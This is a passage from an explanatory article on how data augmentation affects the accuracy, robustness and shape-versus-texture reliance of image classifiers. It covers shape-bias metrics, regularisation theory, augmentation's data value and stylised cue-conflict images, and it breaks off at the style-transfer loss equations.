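# Data augmentation, robustness and texture reliance in image classifiers

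## Image classifiers, augmentation, and the meaning of shape and texture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match those on a large set of labelled photographs. With data augmentation, the classifier trains on altered copies of the photographs (cropped, mirrored, blurred or blended with one another), and each copy usually keeps the label of its original. The practice is nearly universal because it tends to raise accuracy. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the home page of a small standard image collection, Krizhevsky reports that one network's test error was 18% without augmentation and 11% with it.

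Augmentation can also change which visual information a classifier uses. A photograph of a cat contains the cat's outline, the pattern of its fur, some colours and often background objects such as a sofa. Any of these might be enough for the classifier to get the label right, and accuracy does not measure which one it used. Several researchers have found that certain augmentations, especially aggressive random cropping, push classifiers towards texture and away from shape. Studies from 2025 and 2026 dispute how the earlier work measured this, and a good part of the dispute is about what "shape", "texture" and "reliance" mean.

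### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three colour values per pixel. Most research on texture concerns convolutional neural networks, which pass this grid through a stack of layers. In the first layer, a small pattern of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a change from green to red. The weights are the same at every position, so an edge in the corner produces the same response as an identical edge in the centre.

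Each layer's many filters produce many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps. A value in a later layer depends on a larger patch of the original picture, so later layers can respond to combinations such as a curve, an eye or a stretch of fur. A typical network then averages each of the last feature maps into a single number, and a final layer combines these numbers into one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

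Training adjusts the weights in small steps. A loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the correct labels. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure strengthens the classifier's response to whatever pattern in the training images predicts the label, whether that pattern is an outline or a patch of fur.

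ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from 2015, is the convolutional network that appears most often in this literature. It is old for the field, but researchers keep using it because they can compare their results with many earlier ones. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) still tested it alongside much newer models in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a marker for its position, and then applies self-attention, an operation that updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the others. Information from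 opposite corners can therefore combine in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network has to pass it through many local steps. However, a transformer must learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into convolution. When trained on about a million images without strong regularisation, the paper's transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the ResNets.

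Those million images come from ImageNet. The full collection holds over 14 million photographs, but "trained on ImageNet" nearly always means trained on a subset with 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and scenes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, with one label per image. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. Texture has some value on ImageNet if only because many breeds have much the same outline, and a classifier that ignored their coats would struggle to separate them.

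CIFAR-10 is far smaller than ImageNet, with 60,000 colour images (50,000 of them for training) in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the pixel count of a standard ImageNet input, so they show very little fine texture such as fur. A finding about texture on one dataset may well not carry over to the other.

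### Three families of augmentation

*Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018) describes augmentation as a way of teaching invariance. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, and a classifier trained on both versions learns to give them the same label. What the classifier learns to ignore depends on what the augmentation changes, so it makes sense to sort the methods by what they change.

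Geometric augmentation, such as flipping, rotating or cropping, moves pixels without changing their values. For example, a photograph of a horse can be mirrored so that it faces left instead of right. *Appearance-changing* augmentation alters colour, sharpness or noise but leaves every part of the object where it was, as when the same photograph is tinted so that the brown horse turns reddish. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same distinction between geometric and "photometric" changes, though it groups noise separately, with the removal of image regions. Style augmentation, the method of Jackson and colleagues, is an extreme form of appearance-changing augmentation that repaints a training image with random colours and textures while keeping its geometry.

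Mixing augmentation combines two training images into one. MixUp lays one photograph over another, like a double exposure. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and, as *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes it, mixes the labels in proportion. If a piece of a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat. *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps* (Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera, 2025) describes a version in which the composite instead keeps the label of the image that received the patch.

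Random cropping is a geometric augmentation, but unlike a flip, it can remove an object's outline from the picture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes the standard ImageNet recipe, which selects a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture's area, with a width-to-height ratio between roughly 3:4 and 4:3, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The smallest square crop of a square photograph has sides only 28% as long as the original's. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object in an average ImageNet class fills about 36% of the picture. If crop areas are spread evenly over the range, about three crops in ten cover less area than such an object does. A crop that small may contain a horse's flank and none of its outline, but it is still labelled "horse".

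### Clean accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a classifier labels correctly when those images are unaltered and come from the same source as the training images. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's first choice, and sometimes top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top five choices. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up on images that differ from the training images. Measuring it requires separate test sets, and there are a few kinds for ImageNet classifiers.

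One kind of dataset consists of corrupted photographs. ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Another kind uses drawings and other depictions instead of photographs. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes. A third kind consists of stylised images, and the best-known example is Stylized-ImageNet. An algorithm repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the original texture but mostly preserves the overall shape.

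A classifier can be much less accurate on images that differ from the standard test set. A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained with standard random crops reached 76.6% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 22.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.7% on Stylized-ImageNet. Robustness also depends on the type of change. ImageNet-C corrupts the same photographs used to measure clean accuracy, so any loss in accuracy comes from the corruption. A sketch removes both colour and texture, and also reflects the artist's choices about what to draw and how. An augmentation can help against one type of change and do little, or even harm, against another.

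### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict image

A cue is a kind of visual information that a classifier can use. Researchers agree that a cat's outline is a shape cue and its fur is a texture cue, but they agree less about cues that fall between the two.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette. It defines texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means roughly that one part of the region looks much like any other. A wall of bottles is a texture under this definition, but a single bottle is not. Hermann and colleagues used a broader definition that included fur, small repeated units and surface-level noise. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation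 and fine surface detail, and treat colour as a separate cue.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the strictest definition in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, as a honeycomb does, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. They also separate global shape, the overall form, from local shape, the distinctive parts. An iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so only local shape distinguishes them.

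Burgert and colleagues might well count a cat's whiskers as texture because they are fine detail, but whiskers don't form the repeating pattern that Kim and colleagues' definition requires. Eyes and ears are local shape under both definitions, yet a small crop can contain them whole. A classifier that relies mainly on such parts uses shape in one sense but ignores the outline.

Researchers usually test whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture by showing it cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues devised the test and made their images with style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture and imposes the surface statistics of another. Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, so "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The images draw on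 16 broad classes, such as cat, clock and truck. To get a classifier's answer, the evaluator adds up its probabilities over all the ImageNet classes within each broad class (every breed of dog counts towards "dog") and takes the broad class with the highest total.

The summary score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

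The ResNet-50 described above, the baseline in a comparison of augmentations, gave the shape class for 11.7% of cue-conflict images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. This is well below 50%, the usual threshold under which a classifier counts as texture-biased.

However, the test set has 1,200 images whose shape and texture disagree, and the network's answer matched one or the other on only 60.1% of them. The score excludes the remaining 39.9%, or about 480 images, so the 19.5% figure is based on about 140 shape answers and 580 texture answers.

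This makes the score easy to misread. Suppose a change in training cut the texture answers from 48.4% to 30% and left the shape answers at 11.7%. Shape bias would rise from 19.5% to 28%, although the network recognised no more shapes than before. A program that guessed at random among the 16 classes would pick the shape class and the texture class about 6% of the time each, giving it a shape bias of 50%. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Reading the two raw percentages alongside the ratio avoids this problem, where a paper reports them. Papers also differ in how they average. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) generally reports the median of the shape biases for the separate categories, so its figures may not match a ratio over all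 images.

Even when carefully reported, shape bias measures which cue a classifier prefers when shape and texture conflict. Burgert and colleagues argue that this preference differs from reliance, which is how much accuracy the classifier loses when a cue is removed from otherwise ordinary images. A network might follow texture whenever the two cues disagree, perhaps because texture is more conspicuous, and still classify normal photographs quite well after the texture is smoothed away. The two measures can give different results because ordinary photographs rarely contain such conflicts, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

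### Attribution maps

Shape bias is a single number for a whole classifier. An attribution map concerns one image at a time: it is a heat map that scores each part of the picture by its contribution to the classifier's answer. The most common method for convolutional networks is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and the score $y^c$ that the network gives to a class $c$ before softmax. For each feature map it computes the gradient of the score, that is, how much $y^c$ would change if the value at each position $(i,j)$ rose slightly, and averages over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per map:

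$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together and sets everything negative to zero, which leaves only the regions that speak for the class:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The last step enlarges this map to the size of the photograph. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map starts as a 14 by 14 grid, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A bright block over a cat's back marks that region as important to the score, but the block contains both fur and the edge of the body. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their map located the cat easily but was too coarse to show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes showed up only after they combined the map with a second, finer-grained method.

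## Why training on altered images improves generalisation

A classifier generalises well if it is about as accurate on new photographs as on its training photographs. Large networks often fall short because they can fit coincidences in the training set, such as one Afghan hound standing on a red carpet, as easily as patterns that hold everywhere. Augmentation usually narrows the gap in accuracy. The two standard explanations are that altered copies average out some of the coincidences and that they penalise a classifier for depending on whatever the alteration disturbs. The second explanation matters most for texture, because cropping and blurring disturb different features.

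### The augmented objective

Training without augmentation looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Augmentation replaces each image's loss with an average over random alterations $g$ of that image. The alterations come from some distribution $Q$ that the developer chooses, such as "mirror the picture half the time":

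$$\bar R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;\, g x_i, y_i)\big]$$

Augmentation relies on the assumption that the label $y_i$ stays the same whatever $g$ does to the picture, and most of its failures come from cases where this is false.

Nobody computes the inner average exactly, because a single photograph has an enormous number of possible crops. Instead, each training step takes a small batch of images, draws one new alteration for each, and adjusts the weights using the gradient on the altered copies. Chen, Dobriban and Lee point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) that this gradient equals the gradient of $\bar R$ on average, so the procedure minimises the full objective. After 90 passes through the training set, the network has trained on up to 90 versions of each photograph.

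### Averaging over alterations reduces variance

Chen and colleagues use the word *orbit* for the set of all altered versions of an image. Under mirroring, an orbit consists of an image and its reflection. Their main results assume exact invariance, meaning that altered images are as common in the world as the originals. Horses facing left, for instance, would have to be as common as horses facing right.

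Let $f(X)$ be any quantity that depends on a randomly chosen image $X$, such as the loss at some fixed setting of the weights, and let $\bar f(X)$ be its average over the image's orbit. Under exact invariance,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bar f(X) = \mathbb{E}\,f(X), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{g}\, f(gX)\big]$$

Averaging therefore doesn't change the expected loss. It removes the last term, the variance within orbits, and leaves only the variance between them. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance in the same way to explain why augmentation makes estimates of the loss less variable.

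Suppose the loss has a variance of 4 across photographs, and 1 of that comes from which way the animal faces. Averaging the loss over each photograph and its mirror image removes that part, leaving a variance of 3. The mean loss over $n$ photographs then has variance $3/n$ instead of $4/n$. Without the mirror images, the same precision would take a third more photographs. The extra precision helps because training picks the weights with the lowest *estimated* loss, and noise can give poor weights a low estimate.

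Augmentation should help most when training images are scarce, and Chen and colleagues found this in a small experiment. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 fifteen times with no augmentation, fifteen times with random flips, and fifteen times with flips plus random crops. Augmentation raised test accuracy, and it helped more when they used only half of the training images.

Exact invariance rarely holds for photographs. Flipping can produce a mirrored street sign, and cropping can reduce a horse to a patch of flank, but few real photographs look like either. When the altered images differ from real ones, averaging still lowers the variance but introduces a bias, because the classifier minimises its loss on a somewhat different set of pictures. Chen and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how much the alterations vary and how much the altered images differ from the real ones.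 They conclude that augmentation may not always help in practice.

In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) find a similar trade-off by proving an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The bound grows with the mismatch between altered and original images, the amount of information the trained weights retain about the training images, and the variability of the alterations. All three depend on what they call the diameter, the furthest that any alteration moves an image in pixel space. When the diameter is small, the weights still retain a lot of information about individual images, but increasing it also increases the bias. In tests on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, slight rotations and shifts reduced the information retained.

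However, the diameter is a crude measure of how much an alteration to a photograph matters. A mirror flip can change nearly every pixel and be harmless, while repainting an animal's coat might change the pixels less but remove the only evidence of its breed. Neither the bound nor the variance argument distinguishes between shape and texture.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The other explanation does distinguish between cues. It goes back to *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), and its simplest version takes a few lines of algebra.

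Take a linear classifier that multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results to get a score $w\cdot x$. Its loss is the squared difference between the score and the label $y$. Now add random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to every input, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independently for each input. The loss on the noisy copy is

$$\big(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)\big)^2 = (y - w\cdot x)^2 - 2\,(y-w\cdot x)(w\cdot\varepsilon) + (w\cdot\varepsilon)^2$$

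Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. In the last term, the products of noise from two different inputs also average to zero, which leaves $\sum_j w_j^2 s^2$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\big(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)\big)^2\Big] = (y-w\cdot x)^2 + s^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the weight vector. Training on noisy copies is thus the same as training on the clean images with a charge of $s^2$ for every unit of squared weight. Statisticians know the right-hand side as ridge regression. Each weight is also a sensitivity, since $w_j$ is how far the score moves when input $j$ rises by one, so a classifier trained this way avoids depending strongly on any input unless that input earns its cost in accuracy.

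For a neural network, which isn't linear, Bishop expanded the output $f(x+\varepsilon)$ as a Taylor series around the clean image and kept the terms up to $s^2$. The penalty then has two parts. One is the squared gradient $\sum_j(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2$, which takes over the role of the squared weights. The other multiplies the network's error by its second derivatives. Bishop showed that this second-derivative part vanishes, to the same order in the noise, at the point where the total loss is lowest. The network's output there is close to the average label for each input, so the errors cancel. What remains is a charge for sensitivity alone:

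$$s^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Bishop also derived a version for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. In this version, the squared gradient of the output probability $p$ is divided by $p(1-p)$. For the usual sigmoid output, this equals $p(1-p)$ times the squared gradient of the score that goes into the sigmoid. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so noise mostly penalises sensitivity on images that the network classifies with low confidence.

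The network result holds for small noise that is independent across pixels. A crop that discards nine-tenths of a photograph is neither small nor independent, so applying the formula to it directly would be hard to justify. More generally, randomly disturbing a feature during training raises the loss of a model that depends on that feature. An example with two cues shows the consequences.

### A toy model with two cues

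The numbers in this illustrative model do not describe a real classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier receives two numbers, a shape cue $x_S$ and a texture cue $x_T$. Each equals the label plus independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.5, so the cues are equally informative. The classifier computes the score $w_S x_S + w_T x_T$ and outputs its sign as the predicted label.

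Least squares finds the weights that minimise the average squared difference between score and label. The average of $x_S^2$ is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and the same goes for $x_T^2$. The average of $x_S x_T$ is 1, as is the average of each cue times the label. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

$$1.5\,w_S + w_T = 1, \qquad w_S + 1.5\,w_T = 1$$

and the solution is $w_S = w_T = 0.40$. If an image's cues clash, with $x_S = +1$ and $x_T = -1$, the score is exactly zero and the classifier has no preference.

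Now let augmentation disturb the shape cue during training by adding further noise of variance 1. The average of $x_S^2$ rises to 2.5 and nothing else changes:

$$2.5\,w_S + w_T = 1, \qquad w_S + 1.5\,w_T = 1$$

The weights become $w_S = 0.18$ and $w_T = 0.55$. The same clashing image now scores $0.18 - 0.55 = -0.37$, so the classifier labels it by texture. If the augmentation disturbs texture instead, the two weights swap and the classifier labels the image by shape. The texture weight rose above 0.40, even though the augmentation did not alter texture, because it had to compensate for the less reliable shape cue.

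The change barely affects accuracy on undisturbed images. If all the noise follows a bell curve, the original classifier labels 97.7% of them correctly and the shape-disturbed one 96.3%. The two classifiers differ far more on images whose shape cue comes from one class and texture cue from the other, each with its usual noise. The original classifier assigns the texture's class to half of these images, and the shape-disturbed one does so for 81%.

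Setting either cue to zero lowers the accuracy of both classifiers to 92.1%, since only the sign of the remaining cue then matters. The shape-disturbed classifier therefore loses 4.2 points whether shape or texture is removed. By this measure of reliance it treats the cues equally, although it leans heavily on texture when the two conflict.

The toy model differs from real training in several ways. Its training data are unlimited, so augmentation has no sampling variance to reduce, and adding noise can only lower its accuracy. Real training sets are finite, so augmentation can raise accuracy as well as change how much the classifier relies on each cue. The toy model also treats a disturbance as independent noise on a cue that is otherwise intact, whereas a tight crop removes most of the outline and enlarges the fur. Finally, the toy model is given shape and texture as ready-made numbers,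 and least squares finds the best weights directly. A network has to learn its own detectors gradually from pixels, and one cue may be much easier to detect than the other.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks that can learn either a simple but unreliable cue or a more complex one that determines the label. It proves that the easier the unreliable cue is, the more slowly the network learns the reliable one. In its experiments, the network also kept the unreliable cue after learning the reliable one. If texture is easier to learn than shape, a network may come to depend on texture even when augmentation does nothing to encourage it.

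### From the toy to networks

In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) prove a result close to a general form of the toy example. They study networks in which only the last layer learns, and derive a formula that closely approximates the test error when the numbers of features and training examples are both large. In the simplest case, where the alterations preserve the label and leave the average features unchanged, augmentation adds a penalty matrix $\alpha\bar\Lambda$ to the regression. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of altered images in training, and $\bar\Lambda$ measures how much each feature, or combination of features, varies under the alterations. In the toy example, $\bar\Lambda$ would have a 1 for shape and zeros elsewhere.

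An ordinary ridge penalty is equally strong in all directions, but the penalty from augmentation is strongest in the directions that the alterations disturb most. It therefore helps when those directions carry little information about the label and can hurt when they carry a lot. Morisset and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits by removing a 5-by-5 square from the centre of each image and predicting the missing pixels from the rest. Added noise, random masking and a mixture of both all helped when training images were scarce, mostly by lowering variance. In a separate simulation, the bias rose noticeably only when the augmentation was unrealistically strong.

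An analysis that assumes fixed features can't show how augmentation changes which features a network learns. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) addresses this question and opens with an example about cows. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network can learn to detect grass and then memorise the few cows that stand in a desert. In a black-and-white picture, grass is mainly fine texture. Blurring the training images weakens that texture but leaves the cow largely intact, so the network learns mainly from the cow's own features.

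The proof uses a simplified setting in which each image consists of patches. One patch contains a true feature, which comes in $K$ variants (left-facing and right-facing cows, say), and another contains strong random noise that is unique to the image. A two-layer network can fit an image by learning its variant or by memorising its noise. The time to learn a variant is proportional to $1/\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the share of training images that contain it, because every such image pushes the weights in the same direction. The time to memorise doesn't depend on that share, so when a variant is rare, the network memorises the noise in its images before it learns the variant. Once the network fits all its training images, the gradients become tiny and it learns little more about the rare variants.

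The augmentation in the theorem turns each variant into all the others, so each makes up the same share $1/K$ of the enlarged training set, and the network learns all of them instead of memorising training images. In one of the paper's example settings, half of the images contain the common variant and the other half is split among the rare ones. Without augmentation, the network can do little better than guess on the rare half, so its overall error on new images is roughly 25%. With augmentation, the error tends to zero. The proof needs a special activation function, very high-dimensional images and an idealised augmentation that balances the variants perfectly, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how large its effect is in practice.

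Shen and colleagues also experimented with real images, training a small ResNet to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They added a false cue, a fixed row of random pixel values, to some of the training images. The row was in the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures, and the test images had no such row. They then moved the row up or down at random by at most two pixels in each pass through the data and changed nothing else. Test accuracy improved, even in the set-ups where the cat rows and dog rows never overlapped.

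That last detail goes beyond the toy model, in which augmentation shifted the weights by making a cue less informative. In this experiment, the false cue still identified the class wherever it appeared, and the jitter only made it harder to learn. Ordinary random cropping, which moves the row and everything else together, could raise accuracy further. Cropping therefore worked against a superficial cue here, but the 28-by-28-pixel crops kept 77% of each 32-by-32 picture and nearly all of the animal's outline, far more than the tightest ImageNet crops do.

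Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, offer a more favourable account of cropping. In their model each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aeroplane, and either one is enough to identify it. They prove that a three-layer network trained without augmentation learns only one of the two for each class. It then fails on pictures that lack that feature, such as a plane with its nose out of frame. Cropping, changing the colours and masking out a square all weaken one of the features some of the time, and the network then learns both. (They analyse the mixing of two images separately, as a source of robustness to noise.)

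This theory seems to predict that random crops make a classifier use more kinds of evidence, which appears to conflict with the idea that crops push it towards texture. The prediction depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that, when an image contains both features, the augmentation weakens one of them at random, so over many passes the network has to manage without each in turn. That seems reasonable for a nose and a tail, but much less so for an outline and a coat of fur, since a small crop damages the outline far more. When the damage is that uneven, the toy model is probably the better guide. The two accounts are compatible, because crops might teach a network to recognise many separate parts of an animal and still discourage it from using the whole outline.

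### How much data augmentation is worth

Since augmentation stands in for extra photographs, one can ask how many. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, answered this with an exchange rate. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10 with about 200,000 images, and plotted accuracy against the number of training images $x$. A power law of the form $ax^{-c}+b$ fitted each curve well. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

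$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

extra images. In words, one takes the accuracy that augmentation reaches with $x$ images, finds how many images plain training would need to match it, and subtracts the $x$ images already in use.

TrivialAugment, the strongest policy plotted, applies one of 14 changes (to colour, contrast, angle and so on), chosen at random, on top of flips and crops. With 50,000 training images, it helped about as much as adding 100,000 more. This benefit shrank quickly as the training set grew. Horizontal flips helped less with small training sets but, according to the fitted curves, would keep helping up to about 350,000 images.

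Geiping and colleagues explain the difference by two properties, diversity and consistency. TrivialAugment produces very varied images that don't look much like real ones, while a flipped photograph looks like any other photograph. They tested this by replacing every training image with a single altered copy, fixed for the whole of training. With TrivialAugment this lowered accuracy on CINIC-10, so its images were individually worse for training than real ones. But even two or four fixed copies of each image were worth a substantial amount of extra data. This reflects the same trade-off between variance and bias, because as real images are added, augmentation has less variance left to remove but its bias remains.

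Shen and colleagues measured the value of a single altered copy differently. They kept the training set at 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied how many were independent photographs, filling the remaining places with altered copies. As long as at least half the images were independent, an altered copy raised accuracy nearly as much as a new photograph did. No photograph in these training sets had more than one altered copy, which is hardly enough for a network to learn a general invariance to shifts and flips. They take this as evidence that augmentation works by making useful features easier to learn.

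Other results from Geiping and colleagues also suggest that learned invariance is only part of the explanation. They compared networks trained with flip augmentation to networks built to be exactly invariant to flips and trained without it. The augmented networks did better with small and medium training sets, and the invariant ones caught up only as the data grew. If invariance were the whole benefit, the invariant networks should have done at least as well on the smaller sets. In another test, each of ten classes consisted of rotated copies of a single picture, so the test set could never contain a flipped or cropped copy. Training with flips and crops still improved accuracy.

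Part of the remaining benefit may come from randomness in training. Random alterations keep the gradients varied late in training, when an unaugmented network has already fitted its images and its gradients have settled down. The augmented networks also ended up in flatter regions of the loss, meaning their weights could be moved further in a random direction before the loss on the original images rose to a set level. Many researchers associate flatness with better generalisation, but the evidence here is a correlation, and flatness and accuracy may well both result from more varied training images.

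The benefit of augmentation relative to extra clean photographs changes when the test images differ from the training images. On a version of CIFAR-10 corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage, the stronger augmentations helped more than any number of additional clean photographs. This may be because altered images can teach a network about noise, which clean photographs don't show. The result is also a reason to doubt that augmented images should look as natural as possible. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) argue against that assumption in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* and report that training images which depart from the natural distribution can lead to better learned features.

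### When augmentation hurts

The augmented objective keeps the label fixed, so it goes wrong when an alteration destroys the evidence for the label. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn produces a 9 that is still labelled 6. A random crop of a cow in a meadow may contain only grass but keep the label "cow". The classifier can lower its loss on such crops only by treating grass as evidence of cows, the same shortcut that blurring discouraged in the example of Shen and colleagues. In the toy model, an alteration that removes the shape cue entirely reduces that cue's weight to zero and lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 97.7% to 92.1%.

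In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different lower limits on the area of a random crop and examined each class separately. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered it for a minority of classes. Accuracy on "barn spider", one of the worst-affected classes, was 63% when crops kept at least 70% of the picture and 47% at the standard limit of 8%.

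Much of this loss in accuracy was an artefact of the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label even where several would be right, as with two closely related spiders. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks using newer annotations that count any plausible label as correct. For the 50 classes that strong cropping had hurt most, the average loss shrank from 5% to 1%, and the network trained with the strongest cropping was now the most accurate on barn spiders. In such cases, cropping had mainly changed which of two defensible answers the network gave. Some of the damage was real, since 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, down from 83.

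Augmentation lowers accuracy on some classes partly because cropping can make an image of one class look like another. A tight crop of a car can look just like a typical photograph of a wheel, but its label is "car". The network learns to label such pictures "car", and its accuracy on wheels drops. This explains why accuracy on the affected classes kept falling when researchers switched off augmentation for those classes alone. Training on uncropped wheels doesn't help while the network is still training on cropped cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

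## Stylised images and the discovery of texture reliance

In 2018, the usual account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into wheels, ears and whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis. Several findings did not fit it. Networks could still classify pictures after an algorithm had scrambled the overall shape into a texture, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the outline but drop the texture. The alternative, the texture hypothesis, was that textures matter more to these networks than global shapes do. Geirhos and colleagues tested it by showing people and networks the same pictures.

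### Objects without their texture

The experiments began with 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 broad classes. Geirhos and colleagues turned these into greyscale copies, black silhouettes and line drawings made by an automatic edge detector. They also collected 48 pictures of pure texture, such as elephant skin, with three per class. People and networks recognised almost all of the originals, the greyscale copies and the textures. For the networks this was partly by design, because the set included only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings.

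This fits the texture hypothesis, but the paper acknowledges another explanation. The networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed on line drawings because the drawings were unfamiliar, whatever cue they normally used. A cue-conflict image reduces this problem because it looks more like a photograph and contains evidence for two classes at once.

### How style transfer makes a cue-conflict image

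Style transfer needs a content picture $c$ (the cat), a style picture $s$ (the elephant skin) and a network that can already classify photographs. The algorithm looks for a new picture $x$ that resembles $c$ in one respect and $s$ in another. Jackson and colleagues write the two requirements as losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{n_i}\lVert f_i(x) - f_i(c)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{n_i}\lVert G[f_i(x)] - G[f_i(s)]\rVert^2$$

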